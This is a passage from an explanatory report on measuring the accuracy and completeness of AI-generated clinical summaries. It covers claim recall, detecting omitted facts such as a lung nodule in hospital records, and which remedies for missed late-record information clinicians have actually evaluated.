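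- Claim recall = facts in the reference that the summary states ÷ all facts in the reference

Suppose the reference for the man's scan has five facts: there was no clot, there was a nodule, it was 8 millimeters wide, it was in the right lung, and he needs another scan in six months. A summary consisting only of "The scan showed no clot" has 100 percent precision and 20 percent recall.

They used these measures on summaries of 500 abstracts of melanoma trials. Picking out the relevant sentences before summarizing made the summaries more accurate. Giving the summarizer the full abstract as well made them more complete, probably because the summarizer could recover facts the first step had missed. A hospital system that selects passages first might also benefit from giving the summarizer the full text, although the abstracts in this trial averaged only ten sentences.

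### Checking for missing facts

Claim recall requires a list of the facts that should be in the summary. For the abstracts, a model wrote drafts, and medical students and language researchers checked them and revised 21 percent. A hospital has no such list for a new patient, and the doctor's summary is not a safe substitute because it may also omit the nodule. Clinicians who annotated hospital summaries for Adams found critical omissions that existing automatic measures had missed.

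A completeness check therefore has to build its list of facts from the record. It would extract facts from every note, including any text that truncation removed, then combine duplicates, judge which facts matter, and look for each of those in the summary. Processing the notes one at a time would also keep the checking program from overlooking facts because of their position in the record.

Judging importance is the hardest step. In an average stay from the SPEER data, about 446 of the 473 groups of terms did not appear in the doctor's summary. If a program wrongly flagged 5 percent of those 446, it would raise about 22 false alarms per stay. Doctors who already get too many alerts might start ignoring the program. But a program that flags fewer terms could miss the nodule, especially if it treats rarely mentioned facts as unimportant.

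Lin and colleagues' program is a partial version of such a check. Clinicians confirmed more than half of the warnings they reviewed, but the program learned from doctors' summaries which information is important, so it may overlook the same things doctors do.

A narrower check might be more reliable for known risks, because models are good at finding facts on request. The software could prompt the model to report whether any radiologist's report recommends a follow-up scan, then check the summary for that recommendation. This would catch the nodule but not omissions that nobody had thought to ask about.

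### Which methods clinicians have judged on real records

The trials of attention correction, position-independent training, and prompts for focus or balance did not use patient records. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad used them, as did the Kyoto researchers, but both groups' reported gains come from automatic scores. Basu also tested a context selector on real patient records, mainly using a language model to evaluate the results.

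Clinicians or clinical trainees judged the source-linked summaries and Lin and colleagues' lists of possible omissions, but neither test was designed to measure whether a method recovers late information. Fleming and colleagues' test came closest to measuring this. GPT-4 answered somewhat more questions correctly when it read the whole record in chunks, though much of that gain may have come from including text that had previously been cut off.

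Researchers could compare the remedies in the same experiment that would measure position effects in real records, where one nodule report is planted at several depths. They would summarize each record with and without a remedy and have clinicians judge the results. They would need to keep the summaries the same length, because a method could otherwise appear to recover the nodule just by producing longer ones.
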